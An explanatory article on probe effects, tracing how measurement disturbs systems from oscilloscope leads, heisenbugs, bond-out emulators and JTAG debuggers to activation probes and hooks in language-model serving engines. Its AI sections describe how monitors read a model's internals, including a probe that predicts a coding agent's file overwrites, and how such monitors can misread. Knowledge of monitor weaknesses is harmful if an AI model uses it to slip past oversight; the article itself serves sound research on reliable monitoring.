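# Does reading a running AI model's internals change its behaviour? The probe effect from in-circuit debugging to interpretability

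## What a probe effect is, in a processor and in a language model

A probe effect is an unintended change in a system's behaviour caused by measuring it. The idea started in electronics, where touching a circuit with a test lead alters the circuit. Programmers then applied it to debuggers and logging code that alter the programs under examination. More recently, the question of probe effects has come up for large language models. Researchers and some of the companies that run these models read the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, either to study the model or to watch for misuse. One has to measure whether this reading changes the answer, and engineers who debug processors have measured similar effects for decades.

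### Test leads, debuggers and heisenbugs

An oscilloscope graphs voltage against time. To measure a voltage, it must draw a little current from the circuit through the probe tip. *How Oscilloscope Probes Affect Your Measurement*, an application note from the instrument maker Tektronix, compares attaching a probe to soldering a 15-picofarad capacitor between a random point in the circuit and ground, which anyone would expect to change the circuit's behaviour. A probe also adds capacitance and resistance, and engineers call the resulting effect on the circuit loading.

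The circuit's source resistance R<sub>s</sub> and the lead's input resistance R<sub>in</sub> divide the voltage, so the instrument measures only the fraction R<sub>in</sub>/(R<sub>s</sub> + R<sub>in</sub>). If R<sub>in</sub> is ten times R<sub>s</sub>, the reading is one eleventh too low, the 9.09% error that Keysight's *Resistive Loading Effects* gives. Ordinary leads have an input resistance of ten million ohms, which makes the loss negligible. In Tektronix's example, a 5-volt source still reads 4.9995 volts.

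Capacitance causes more trouble, because a capacitor passes current more easily the faster the signal changes. *Probing High-Speed Digital Designs*, an article for engineers of fast circuit boards, describes an 8-picofarad oscilloscope probe that delayed the rising edge of a signal by about 200 picoseconds. A 1-picofarad probe had no material effect on the same edge. This delay can matter because a digital chip samples its inputs at fixed instants, and a late edge can mean that an input isn't steady just before and after sampling, as it must be. A probe can also improve a signal. The article opens with a broken signal that works only while the engineer's instrument is touching it.

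A heisenbug is a software fault that disappears or changes when someone tries to observe it. Bruce Lindsay, an IBM database researcher who was present when the word was coined, says in ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Bruce Lindsay* that the problem typically goes away when the programmer turns on tracing or changes a parameter. The cause is often the timing of concurrent executions or where the program's data happened to land in memory. Gait (1985), in *A debugger for concurrent programs*, used "probe effect" for the possibility that a debugger masks the synchronization errors in the program it runs on.

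The pun on the physicist Werner Heisenberg is slightly misleading, because ordinary digital measurement is nowhere near any limit set by physics. *Probing High-Speed Digital Designs* makes this point, and a better probe lead disturbs the circuit less. In software, too, the size of the effect depends on the tool. In *Non-intrusive debug*, Walls raises embedded developers' worry that code with tracing added is no longer the code that will ship. He considers the impact negligible for most applications, except in systems, or parts of systems, whose real-time behaviour is critical.

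### Two meanings of "probe"

On a chip, a debug probe is the hardware that connects a debugger to a processor. It carries commands in and values out.

An activation is a number, or vector of numbers, that a neural network computes between its input and its output. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads activations and estimates some property, such as whether a request is harmful. The simplest kind computes a score w·x + b, where x is an activation vector, w is a set of learned weights and b is a constant. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the word "probe" for such classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained probes on each layer of image-recognition networks, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and took care that the measurements "never influence the model itself".

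A recent example comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, Sarfati ran a language model as a coding agent on real software bugs, with one tool, which executes shell commands. Sarfati tested whether the model's activations already indicate that its next command will change a file that existed before the agent started. The activation probe reads one vector of 4,096 numbers at the token that opens a tool call, before the model writes any of the command. To determine whether a command had changed such a file, Sarfati compared the files on disk with a snapshot from the start of the session.

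Sarfati tested the activation probe on 350 commands from software projects that were not used to train it. Half of the commands changed an existing file, and each was paired with a harmless command of the same general type. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.9859. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. At the threshold Sarfati set, the probe caught 93.8% of the overwrites and flagged 2.9% of the harmless commands.

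The classifier in this example only does arithmetic on a copy, so any disturbance to the model would come from the code that makes the copy. That code is more like a debug probe than the classifier is. What the copying code might disturb depends on how the model runs.

### How a language model produces a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give a convenient description of them. The model first turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts: an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a second part, the MLP, which works on each position separately. Every part reads from a running sum of vectors and adds its own result back. That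 running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$x_0 = W_E\,t, \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + f_i(x_i), \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,x_n$$

where t stands for the input tokens, W<sub>E</sub> turns them into vectors, f<sub>i</sub> is the i-th attention or MLP part, and W<sub>U</sub> turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The sum makes the later steps depend on all the earlier ones, so a small change in one f<sub>i</sub> can reach everything downstream.

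The software then uses the scores to pick a token. In greedy decoding, it always takes the token with the highest score; otherwise it draws one at random, favouring tokens with high scores. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

### How a serving engine runs it

Hardware can carry out these equations in more than one way. A company with many users runs its model inside a serving engine, such as vLLM, which is open-source and widely used. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes an engine that works in steps. In each step, it selects which waiting requests to run, computes the model for all of them together, picks a token for each, and returns whatever is finished. The requests it computes together in one step are called a batch. The engine lays the batch's tokens end to end in one long sequence and uses masks to keep each request from attending to other requests' tokens.

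The work itself happens on a graphics processor, or GPU, as a series of kernels. A kernel is a single program that runs on the GPU, such as one matrix multiplication. Normally a kernel writes its results to the GPU's main memory and the next one reads them back, which takes time. Kernel fusion merges several operations into one kernel, so the values passed between them never reach main memory. Launching kernels one by one from Python, the language most model code is written in, is also slow, so vLLM records CUDA graphs when it starts up. A CUDA graph is a sequence of GPU operations that the engine replays without running the Python code that produced it. Running the ordinary Python code at every step instead is called eager mode.

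Researchers usually access activations with a hook, which is code attached to a point in a model that runs each time the computation reaches that point. In PyTorch, the library most of these models are written in, a forward hook runs after a component has computed its output. PyTorch's documentation describes *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, which adds a hook to all components at once, as "only intended for debugging/profiling purposes". A forward hook can also return a new value, which replaces the output. Researchers can therefore use the same mechanism for passive reading, which copies activations and writes nothing back, and for intervention, which overwrites activations or adds to them.

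A Python hook does not work with a replayed CUDA graph, because the replay runs no Python. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM that allows such hooks only in eager mode and by default builds the copying into the graphs. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) also builds the copying into the graphs, using ordinary GPU kernels that are recorded once and run again on every replay. Both methods change how the engine runs, since eager mode does without the recorded graphs and built-in copying adds kernels.

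### Can copying a number change anything?

There is a strong case that reading a language model's activations cannot change its behaviour. A voltage sags when something draws current from it, but a program can read a stored number without changing it. The equations above contain no term for an observer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the monitored model generates its activations anyway, so the activation probe is the only added computation. On this view, reading the activations may add some time but does not affect the model's answers.

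Electrical engineers take the opposite view, that every instrument loads what it measures. An ideal oscilloscope probe would draw no current, but Tektronix explains that nobody can build one, because without some current there would be no voltage to display. Copying a language model's activations takes up GPU memory, and the copy has to travel to the main processor over a link of limited speed.

Less obviously, adding a hook can also change the value it is meant to copy. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, point out that a hook forces the activation at that point into the GPU's main memory, in the model's storage format. A fused kernel might otherwise have carried the value from one operation to the next at 32-bit precision, but the engine may now have to round it to 16 bits and convert it back. The copying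 itself does not change the value, but the rounding may make it slightly different from the one the engine would otherwise have used.

Much of the disagreement is about what "the computation" means. Passive reading leaves the mathematical function unchanged, but if the computation includes the GPU's rounding, two ways of executing the same function may give results that differ in some bits. The comparison with electrical probes is also imperfect, because a test lead always draws some current, whereas a digital copy can leave the output bitwise identical, meaning equal in every bit. An engineer can't predict from either the mathematical view or the electrical comparison whether reading at a particular hook on a particular engine will change the output.

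### Running it with and without

To test for a probe effect, an investigator runs the same system on the same input twice, once with the instrument and once without, and compares the outputs, timing and internal values.

Electrical engineers routinely make this comparison. Keysight tabulates the currents in one type of logic gate with and without a 500-ohm oscilloscope probe. When the gate's output is high, the probe reduces its current only slightly, from 20 to 18.4 milliamperes. When the output is low, the current drops from 4.2 to 0.7 milliamperes, so low that the gate has difficulty reaching its low voltage. An engineer who tested only the high state would have concluded that the probe was harmless, because a paired run covers only the conditions tested.

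Internal values are hard to compare between runs, because nobody can see them in the run without the instrument. One workaround is to leave a reference instrument in place for both runs. The 200-picosecond delay came from such a comparison, in which a high-quality reference lead stayed on the circuit to measure what each additional lead did to the signal. With a language model, we can also compare the final scores, which the engine computes anyway. Comparing scores is a stricter test than comparing text, because the scores can change without changing which token scores highest.

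Language models add a further difficulty because two runs may differ even with no instrument present. When the software picks tokens at random, a single changed answer does not show that the instrument caused the change. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes drawing many outputs under each condition and testing whether the two collections differ by more than chance. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but both runs should also use the same batch and kernels for a clean comparison.

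A useful control is a sham run, which follows the same procedure but makes no intervention. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) studied whether models can report interventions on their own activations, and asked the same questions in sham runs, so that a model that always reports a change scores no better than chance. The equivalent control for a probe effect is to compare two runs without the instrument. If they differ as often as runs with and without it do, the difference is no evidence that the instrument changed the model's behaviour. Ferrara also used an equivalence test, which puts an upper limit on how large an effect could be. This is more useful than merely failing to find an effect, particularly for an operator who wants to leave an instrument switched on.

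### Perturbing and misreading

An instrument can also misread a system without perturbing it. *Probing High-Speed Digital Designs* describes engineers who tried everything they knew to cure an oscillation in a circuit before finding that it existed only in the measuring equipment. The reverse also happens, when an instrument disturbs a circuit but its display looks fine. Tektronix describes a lead that visibly degrades the signal at the test point, after which the equipment reconstructs something close to the original shape for the screen.

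Sarfati's first attempt at the overwrite detector was a case of misreading. The agent had a dedicated editing tool as well as the shell, and the activation probe scored 0.9807. But 561 of the 579 overwrites went through the editing tool, and a scorer given only the identity of the next tool reached 0.9590. Most of the probe's apparent ability to predict overwrites was therefore an ability to predict the tool. The score would have been misleading even if the activations had been copied exactly and the model had not been disturbed. Sarfati removed the editing tool and matched the commands by type to get the later result.

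A paired run would not have caught this, because the agent could behave identically in both runs. Misreading needs separate checks. Some test what a score stands for, as Sarfati's matched commands do, and others test whether the right values were copied. In a serving engine that replays the same graph at every step, a buffer might still hold activations from an earlier step. In *Language Model Security Modules*, the capture code writes the current step number next to each copy, and the monitor compares it with the expected number.

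## Bond-out chips: debugging on a special version of the processor

When engineers built digital systems from separate components, they could measure almost any signal with an oscilloscope, because the signals ran along tracks on a circuit board. The microprocessor moved many of those signals inside one chip. Electronic Design's *The History Behind Vanishing Visibility* describes how engineers then turned to a new instrument, the in-circuit emulator.

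An in-circuit emulator replaces the processor on a prototype board. The engineer pulls the processor out of its socket and plugs in a connector, typically cabled to a box of memory and control circuits. The board runs its program as before, but the engineer can now stop it at a chosen point, examine the registers and read a record of what the processor did. The name is confusing today because "emulator" usually means software that imitates a machine. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal already called it a misnomer in July 1997, because the device contained a real processor. Traditional in-circuit emulators cost between $35,000 and $50,000.

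*In-Circuit Emulators* (Ganssle, 2020) describes a simple way to stop a program at a chosen address. Ganssle designed and sold an emulator for small processors. The emulator had one bit of memory for each of the 65,536 addresses the processor could use. To stop at address 0x1234, the engineer set the bit for that address. The emulator looked up every address that appeared on the processor's pins and halted when it found a set bit.

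This works only if the addresses reach the pins. They don't when the 8051, an Intel microcontroller, runs a program held in memory on the chip itself. Lauterbach's *ICE Emulator for 8051* (2019) explains that an emulator built around an ordinary 8051 needs the program to be in external memory. Debugging a product that runs from on-chip memory requires a special version of the processor, known as a bond-out chip.

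### Bringing the hidden signals out

A chip's package contains a small piece of silicon with metal pads, and thin wires connect the pads to the package's pins. The manufacturer can leave some pads unconnected. On a bond-out chip, extra connections carry internal signals to pins where an emulator can use them. The 8051E, the bond-out version of the 8051, had pins for the address and data buses. According to Hackaday, Intel developed it before the ordinary 8051, and it was larger and more expensive.

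Intel also made bond-out versions of its x86 processors from the 80186 to the 80486. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *In-Circuit Emulation* (1997) reports that these used the same silicon as the production chips, on which the extra pins were usually unconnected. The article demonstrates this with an ordinary 80386 or 80486, which hangs if a program sets one undocumented bit and then executes a certain interrupt instruction, because the processor is waiting for emulator hardware that isn't there.

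The 80286 package had five unused pins for this purpose. The blogger rep lodsb, in *Intel 286 secrets*, pieced together from a patent what each of them did:

1. While the program runs, the emulator watches the address and data lines. These don't show which instructions the processor executes, because it fetches instructions in advance and may never use them. Two of the extra pins therefore output the length of each instruction, which lets the emulator keep track of the queue.
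2. When the emulator detects the event that the engineer specified, it signals the processor on another pin.
3. The processor saves its registers to memory inside the emulator and begins to run debugging code from there. The last two pins control these memory accesses. The ordinary control lines stay idle, so the processor looks dormant from the board.
4. When the engineer has finished, an instruction named LOADALL restores the registers and the program continues.

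The 80286 stopped a few instructions late, so the engineer saw the registers slightly after the event. The 80386 largely solved this with on-chip registers for up to four breakpoints, which could stop a program exactly at the chosen instruction.

### What the emulator did to the board

Even with identical silicon, the emulator changed the processor's electrical connection to the board. The patent *In-circuit emulator* explains that the control circuits were too large to fit at the socket, so the signals had to travel along cables and through buffers (amplifying circuits), which both add delay.

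Intel's *I2ICE Integrated Instrumentation and In-Circuit Emulation System* (1986) gives figures for this effect with an 8086 at 10 MHz. The 8086 had no bond-out version, so the differences in the table come from the equipment around the processor.

| | 8086 chip | Emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Longest delay before the address is valid | 50 ns | 64.5 ns |
| Time for which incoming data must be steady before the clock edge | 5 ns | 21.1 ns |
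| Current an address/data line can sink as an output | 2.5 mA | 24 mA |
| Largest current an address/data line draws as an input | 0.01 mA | 0.20 mA |

With the emulator in the socket, the address could arrive 14.5 nanoseconds later and the data had to be ready 16.1 nanoseconds earlier. Together, these changes cut the time the board's memory had to respond by 30.6 nanoseconds, almost a third of a clock cycle. A board with time to spare would run normally, but one designed close to the chip's limits might fail only during debugging. At 5 MHz, both timings were within the chip's specification.

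The output current could have the opposite effect, because the emulator could sink nearly ten times as much as the 8086. A board that overloaded the processor's outputs might therefore work with the emulator and fail with the real chip. This kind of mismatch is more dangerous because the engineer would have no reason to look for a fault until the real chip replaced the emulator.

Capacitance slowed the signals further. The 8086 emulator put up to 70 picofarads on most lines, more than four times the 15-picofarad capacitor in Tektronix's comparison. For its 80386 emulator, Intel reduced the figure to 25 picofarads per line and used no cable between the processor module and the board, because the frequencies were too high for one. Any adapter, extender or pin protector in the socket adds to the load. On a board with poor timing margins, the added load may make the processor malfunction and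 produce an erratic trace that looks like a software fault.

The 80386 emulator also drew up to 0.7 amperes from the board on top of the processor's own current. Heat became a concern with later processors such as the 80486 and the Pentium, which ran hot even without extra circuitry around them. Intel supplied an isolation board to protect the 80386 emulator from faults such as shorted signals during the first test of an unproven board. The isolation board limited the clock input to 16 MHz, half the 32 MHz that a 16 MHz 80386 normally received.

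Memory caused other differences. The 1986 emulator could supply the prototype with 32 to 288 kilobytes of its own fast memory, which ran at full speed up to 10 MHz. If the finished product had slower memory, the program would run faster on the emulator than in the product, unless the engineer added wait states, clock cycles in which the processor waits for memory. The program could also use the host computer's memory, but this added about 25 wait states to each access. An 8086 memory access normally takes four clock cycles, so the wait states made it roughly seven times as long.

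In one case, reading a value could disturb the system. When the engineer wrote to memory through the emulator, the emulator normally read the value back to check it. Some boards give input and output devices their own memory addresses, and Intel warned that reading one of these could change the device's state. A device might, for example, clear a flag when the flag is read. The engineer could turn off the check.

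Users disagreed about how much this mattered. Dr. Dobb's Journal's July 1997 column, written after eight years of using emulators, says that they mostly ran at full processor speed, so hard-to-find race conditions between software and hardware still appeared. Electronic Design reports that it "wasn't uncommon" for a system to work with the production chip and fail with the bond-out chip or emulator connection. Both can be right, because a race condition can still occur despite a small delay if the parts of the system keep roughly the same relative timing, while a signal that misses its deadline by a few nanoseconds may cause a failure unrelated to the program.

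### When the silicon was different too

Many emulators did not use the same silicon as the product, and some of their manuals list the differences. Atmel's ICE50, from 2002, used programmable logic to imitate a range of the company's AVR microcontrollers. The *ICE50 User Guide* states that the emulator's analogue-to-digital converter, which turns a voltage into a number, had an internal reference of 2.5 volts instead of the real chip's 2.56 volts. A converter compares its input with the reference, so the emulator's readings were 2.4% too high. An engineer who calibrated a sensor with the emulator would have built that error into the product.

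Early versions of the ICE50's firmware also swapped two bits of the converter's result, a fault Atmel corrected in version 1.2. A permanent difference was that the emulator's power consumption didn't fall in sleep mode as the real chip's did, so anyone designing a battery-powered product had to measure its sleep current on a production part.

NEC lists timing differences as "permanent restrictions" in the manual for one of its emulators. The emulator's timing differed from the real chip's by two or three clock cycles when leaving standby mode. Unlike the real chip, the emulator did not wait for its oscillator to stabilise after a reset. Various peripherals kept running after the engineer stopped the program. In the manual for another emulator, NEC attributes small differences to the interface circuit, which used a gate array and other logic in place of the real chip's pins.

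Lauterbach documents that the real 8051 has a Schmitt trigger on its reset input, while the emulator had none. A Schmitt trigger is a circuit that switches at a higher voltage when the signal rises than when it falls, so small amounts of noise don't switch it back and forth. The real chip might therefore reset cleanly on a signal that caused errors in the emulator. Lauterbach advises users who see errors to check the reset line for spikes, noise or edges slower than 10 microseconds.

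A manufacturer with a separate bond-out design also had to fix every bug in both chips. Until it did, an engineer debugging on the bond-out chip could spend time on bugs that weren't in the production chip, or miss some that customers would encounter.

The engineer could at least run the paired comparison by putting the production chip back in the socket, but could not see the internal signals while doing so. The emulator let the engineer watch a program run in real time with real inputs and outputs, which a simulation on a larger computer often could not do. But the program was running on different hardware from the product that shipped. Researchers have a similar problem when they study their own copy of a language model instead of the deployed one.

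### Faster clocks, soldered chips and the Pentium

As clock cycles got shorter, the delays from an emulator's buffers and cables did not shrink proportionally. A cycle at 33 MHz lasts about 30 nanoseconds, so the 30.6 nanoseconds that the 8086 emulator took from the memory's response time would have used up the whole cycle. Manufacturers built faster emulators, but doing so became harder with each generation. According to Dr. Dobb's Journal, Intel's sales staff said nobody could design a full emulator for the 33 MHz 80486, although Intel later produced one.

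Packaging also caused problems, because as processors gained more pins, the connection to the board became expensive and unreliable. By the mid-1990s, many processors were soldered directly onto the board (surface-mounted), so there was often no socket to plug an emulator into. Ganssle had trouble with both changes and sold the emulator business in 1997, and the market eventually disappeared. Bond-out chips were also becoming less economical, because chip makers were producing more specialised processors and each one needed its own bond-out version.

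With the Pentium, Intel abandoned the bond-out approach and put the debugging controls on the production chip. *ICE Mode and the Pentium Processor* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1997) describes the new system, which Intel called probe mode. A few pins not used for the processor's ordinary work carry commands and data one bit at a time. External equipment can use a pin named R/S# to request that the processor stop, and the processor uses another, PRDY, to signal that it is ready for debugging commands.

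The older processors looked dormant while they ran a hidden debugging program, but in probe mode the Pentium stops fetching and decoding instructions, and the debugger feeds commands directly to its execution units. The article calls this "nonintrusive" because the processor's state changes only if a command changes it. That is true of the registers, but the rest of the machine keeps running. Interrupts wait until the processor leaves probe mode, and because the cache can stay switched on, a command that reads memory may change what the cache holds.

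Engineers lost some visibility in exchange. Intel's debugging equipment for the Pentium cost less than $10,000, but unlike a full emulator, it could not record a trace of executed instructions or stop on arbitrary bus events. An Electronic Design article by someone who helped pioneer on-chip debugging in 1988 describes the same trade-off on other processors. Developers were disappointed that they could see less but relieved that their tools had stopped causing faults.

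Bond-out chips have not disappeared completely. eTesters' *Emulation Adapters*, a vendor's catalogue page, explains that the production versions of some advanced 32-bit microcontrollers don't offer full program and data tracing. The manufacturers supply "emulation devices" with extra pins for this purpose, so an engineer who needs a complete trace must still record it on a different chip from the one in the product.

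## JTAG, breakpoints and trace: debugging on the production chip

Most engineers now debug on the same chip that goes into the product. They connect to it through a few pins that an industry group originally designed for finding bad solder joints on circuit boards. This removes the main problem with bond-out chips, which could differ from the production chip. But a debugger can still change the system's timing, and in a system with motors, timers or several threads, that may be enough to create a fault or hide one.

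### From solder joints to registers

Factories used to test an assembled board by pressing a "bed of nails" onto it, an array of metal pins that touched the connections between chips. As chips became smaller and more complex, the pins could no longer reach every connection. *A Look at Boundary Scan From a Designer's Perspective* (1994) recounts how several European and North American companies formed the Joint Test Action Group, or JTAG, in 1985 to solve this problem. Their solution became the IEEE 1149.1 standard in 1990, but engineers commonly call it JTAG.

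The group's design builds small circuits into each chip to do the job of the nails. One of these circuits, called a boundary-scan cell, sits at each of the chip's inputs and outputs, where it can read the signal or replace it. The cells form a chain that passes bits along one at a time. To test a connection, the test equipment shifts a pattern of bits into the chain through one pin, and the cells put those bits onto the board's tracks. The cells in the chip at the other end of the connection capture what arrives, and the equipment shifts the result out through another pin. Two more pins carry a clock and a signal that selects the mode.

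The standard also lets chip designers put other registers behind the same four pins, and they used this to reach debugging circuits inside the processor. Texas Instruments says that it invented this use of JTAG, and that JTAG replaced in-circuit emulation partly because emulation became prohibitively expensive for processors faster than 200 MHz. Many microcontrollers with processor cores from the British company Arm offer a version with two signal wires, called Serial Wire Debug.

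Texas Instruments describes JTAG as moving data on and off the chip "non-intrusively, without interrupting the executing device". But Rinkes (2005), one of its own engineers, wrote in *Processor Know Thyself* that even a simple memory read over JTAG makes the processor execute code, which disturbs its caches and may hide or trigger errors. The two descriptions probably refer to different steps. Shifting bits through the port doesn't involve the processor, but reading memory does unless the chip has a separate circuit for it. Rinkes was arguing for such circuits, including one that reads and writes memory while the program runs.

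Manufacturers may also close the port on the finished product, because anyone who can connect to it might copy the program. The guide *SWD, JTAG & Debug Probes* explains that STM32 microcontrollers have a setting that permanently disables debug access. An engineer investigating a fault on a locked device has to reproduce it on another unit whose port is still open.

### Breakpoints and watchpoints

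A breakpoint stops the program when it reaches a chosen instruction. To set a software breakpoint, the debugger overwrites that instruction in memory with one that halts the processor, then restores the original before the program continues. The program in memory therefore differs slightly from the one the engineer wanted to test. This can affect how the program runs even before it reaches the breakpoint. According to Rinkes, writing the new instruction invalidates the entire cache on some processors, and the resulting delay could make a tight loop miss its deadline.

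A hardware breakpoint doesn't alter the program. The chip contains comparators, circuits that compare the address of the current instruction with a stored one and halt the processor if the two match. The comparators work in parallel with the processor, so they don't slow the program before the breakpoint triggers.

Hardware breakpoints are scarce. Ganssle's emulator could mark any of 65,536 addresses, but Arm's Cortex-M3 and M4 processors have only six comparators for breakpoints. When these run out, most debuggers switch to software breakpoints, which are slow to set in flash memory because the debugger has to erase and rewrite a whole sector to change one instruction. Some tools give a warning instead, and others silently fail to set the breakpoint, so an engineer who sees no halt might wrongly conclude that the program never reached that line.

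Adding a condition to a breakpoint can slow a program down. Rinkes gives the example of an error that appears the 10,078th time a line runs. An ordinary breakpoint halts the program 10,078 times, and each time the debugger increments a counter and tests it. If each halt lasted a millisecond, the halts would add about ten seconds to the run. Comparators that handle the condition on the chip avoid these halts.

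A watchpoint stops the program when a piece of data changes, which helps an engineer find out what is overwriting a variable. Hardware watchpoints also use comparators, typically four on a Cortex-M3 or M4, and they too don't slow the program until they trigger. For a software watchpoint, the widely used free debugger GDB runs the program one instruction at a time and tests the variable after each, which is hundreds of times slower than normal, according to *Setting watchpoints* in its manual. Embecosm's *The watch Command* adds that the slowdown is even worse over a remote link, where each step takes several messages.

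The engineer may get a software watchpoint without asking for one. According to GDB's wiki, each debug register on an x86 processor covers up to 4 bytes, and GDB switches to single-stepping if the engineer asks to watch a structure larger than 16 bytes. Two similar requests can therefore affect the program's timing very differently.

### What keeps moving after a halt

Halting the processor leaves most of the chip around it running. Microchip's *Advanced Debugging (AVR® JTAG/debugWIRE devices)* describes the consequences for AVR microcontrollers, the family that the ICE50 emulator imitated.

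Suppose the program hits a breakpoint while the chip is sending a byte over a serial line. While the program is halted, the serial circuit finishes sending the byte and sets a flag to show that it is done. The flag is already set when the engineer steps to the next instruction, whereas in normal running the program would have executed more instructions first. If the program contains code that waits for the flag, that code does not have to wait during debugging, and a fault in it may stay hidden.

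In another example from Microchip, one instruction writes a value to a group of output pins and the next reads the pins back. At full speed, the program reads the wrong value, because the new one hasn't yet reached the circuit that samples the pins. The programmer needs to separate the two with an instruction that does nothing. This fault is a heisenbug, because when an engineer steps through the same code, the pins have time to settle and the program always reads the right value.

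Stepping can also make correct code fail. Some registers accept a value only within a certain number of clock cycles after the program enables them. The peripheral clock may run for millions of cycles between two steps, so the value arrives too late. Microchip advises engineers to run the whole sequence at full speed and halt afterwards.

The watchdog timer always stops during a halt, whereas the engineer can choose whether the other timers stop. A watchdog resets the chip if the program fails to restart the timer regularly, which rescues a product that has hung. If it kept counting during a halt, any long halt would end in a reset. But because it stops, an engineer can step through code that takes too long without seeing the reset that customers would get.

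Intel warned users of its emulators that reading a device's register could change the device's state. Microchip's debugging software avoids this by not reading such registers during a halt, so the engineer doesn't see their values, but the program continues undisturbed.

Halting the processor can damage the equipment it controls. Rinkes notes that the voltages driving a motor stay on when the processor stops. If the processor was moving the head of a disk drive, the head may crash into the platter. An emergency stop button that works by interrupting the processor also does nothing during a halt. Some chips therefore allow chosen interrupts to keep running while the main program is halted. This protects the machinery, but it won't reveal bugs caused by interactions between the interrupts and the halted program.

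### A logging call that misses a deadline

If halting the program is too disruptive, engineers usually let it run and have it log what it does, but logging takes time too. The following example uses invented but realistic numbers.

A timer starts a motor's control loop every 1,000 microseconds (µs). The loop reads the motor's position, calculates its speed and adjusts the voltage, which takes 820 µs and leaves 180 µs to spare. The engineer wants to check the speed, so they add a call that converts it to text and places it in a buffer. The call takes 250 µs:

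$$820 + 250 = 1{,}070\ \text{µs} > 1{,}000\ \text{µs}$$

Each pass now takes 70 µs too long. The next pass can't start until the current one finishes, so the loop runs about 935 times a second instead of 1,000. The program calculates speed by dividing the distance moved by 1,000 µs, but the readings are now 1,070 µs apart. The result is 7% too high, and the controller slows the motor to compensate. Once the motor settles, the logged speed matches the target, but the real speed is about 6.5% too low.

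Logging less often does not fully solve the problem. If the engineer logs only every tenth pass, each logged pass still finishes 70 µs late, even though the processor is busy only 84.5% of the time on average.

Semihosting, though convenient, would be worse. The program sends its text to the debugger on the engineer's computer, and the processor halts until the computer has processed it. *SWD, JTAG & Debug Probes* reports that these halts last milliseconds, so a single call would take at least one period of this loop. Semihosting can also make a program depend on the debugger, so that it crashes at the first call if none is connected.

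It would be much faster to store the speed as a plain number in memory and let a separate circuit on the chip read it out. If storing the number took 1 µs, the pass would take 821 µs and meet its deadline.

### Race conditions

The logging call in the control loop causes a fault by taking time. In a program with several threads, even a short delay may change the order in which the threads act. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on that order.

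Suppose a shared counter stands at 5, and two threads each increment it by reading it, adding one and writing the result back. Thread A reads 5 at time 0 and writes 6 at 2 µs. Thread B reads the counter at 1 µs, before A has written, so it also gets 5 and writes 6 at 3 µs. The counter ends at 6 instead of 7 because one of the additions is lost.

If the programmer puts a 5 µs logging call before A's read, A reads the counter at 5 µs. By then B has written 6, so A writes 7. The bug is still in the code, but the result is correct whenever logging is on.

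A delay in a different place can have the opposite effect. Suppose B normally reads the counter at 4 µs, well after A has written, so the program works. If the programmer puts the logging call between A's read and A's write, A doesn't write until 7 µs, so B reads the old value and the program loses an addition. The logging exposes a fault that was already there but rarely or never showed. Some testing tools deliberately insert delays to expose such faults.

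Breakpoints have a similar effect on a larger scale, because halting one thread lets the others run ahead. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey note in *Debugging Parallel Programs with Instant Replay* (1987) that halting a process affects every process that communicates with it, directly or indirectly.

### How large the effect is in practice

Gait's 1985 paper on a debugger for concurrent programs treated the probe effect as a principal concern. The debugger gave each process its own set of windows, where the programmer could see how the processes synchronised and where they deadlocked. Gait planted synchronisation errors in example programs, and the probe effect did not prevent the programmer from locating them with the debugger. However, planted errors may be less sensitive to timing than accidental ones. Gait then devoted a separate paper to the effect, *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs*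 (1986).

Song (2015) measured the effect directly in *Dynamic Analysis of Embedded Software*, a doctoral thesis at Arizona State University. One test program drew lines that followed a mouse, with one thread to receive the mouse movements, another to draw the lines and a third to look for straight lines in the input. Song replayed 4,445 recorded mouse movements at different speeds and counted how many the program missed because the receiving thread wasn't ready.

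In the other program, six threads passed items through two queues. When a queue was too full or empty for a thread to proceed, the thread slept briefly and tried again, and Song counted these retries. Song ran each program on its own and with two analysis tools, a cache simulator and a detector for data races. A data race occurs when two threads access the same variable, at least one of them writes to it, and the program doesn't determine which goes first. The table also includes Song's own recording tool, which logs only synchronization and input or output.

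| | No tool | Recording tool | Race detector | Cache simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse inputs missed at 150 per second | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 16.8% |
| Mouse inputs missed at 300 per second | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 36.1% |
| Mouse inputs missed at 450 per second | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 45.5% |
| Times a queue of length 5 was full | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| Times a queue of length 5 was empty | 7.5 | 8.1 | 56.3 | 191.9 |

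The mouse program normally used less than 10% of the processor's time, yet with the cache simulator it missed almost half of its inputs at the highest rate. As in the control loop, a low average load did not guarantee that the program was ready at the right moment. The two analysis tools also had very different effects, so it would be hard to predict the size of a tool's effect just from knowing that it adds code.

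The tools interfered with the two programs in different ways. Watson's (2022) Cambridge lecture, *Kernels and Tracing*, distinguishes changes in a program's speed relative to external events from changes relative to other processor cores. The mouse program was affected in the first way, because the mouse did not slow down when the program did. The queue program had no outside input, and its behaviour changed because the tools delayed some threads more than others. Watson also lists effects on the processor's caches and on its branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which way the program will go next.

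### Hardware trace

To avoid adding code to the program, engineers can use a trace unit, a circuit beside the processor that records which instructions it executes. Arm's version is the Embedded Trace Macrocell (ETM). It compresses the record into packets and typically sends them through dedicated pins to a debug probe with a large memory. Software on the engineer's computer then reconstructs the path the program took, using a copy of the program to fill in the instructions the packets leave out.

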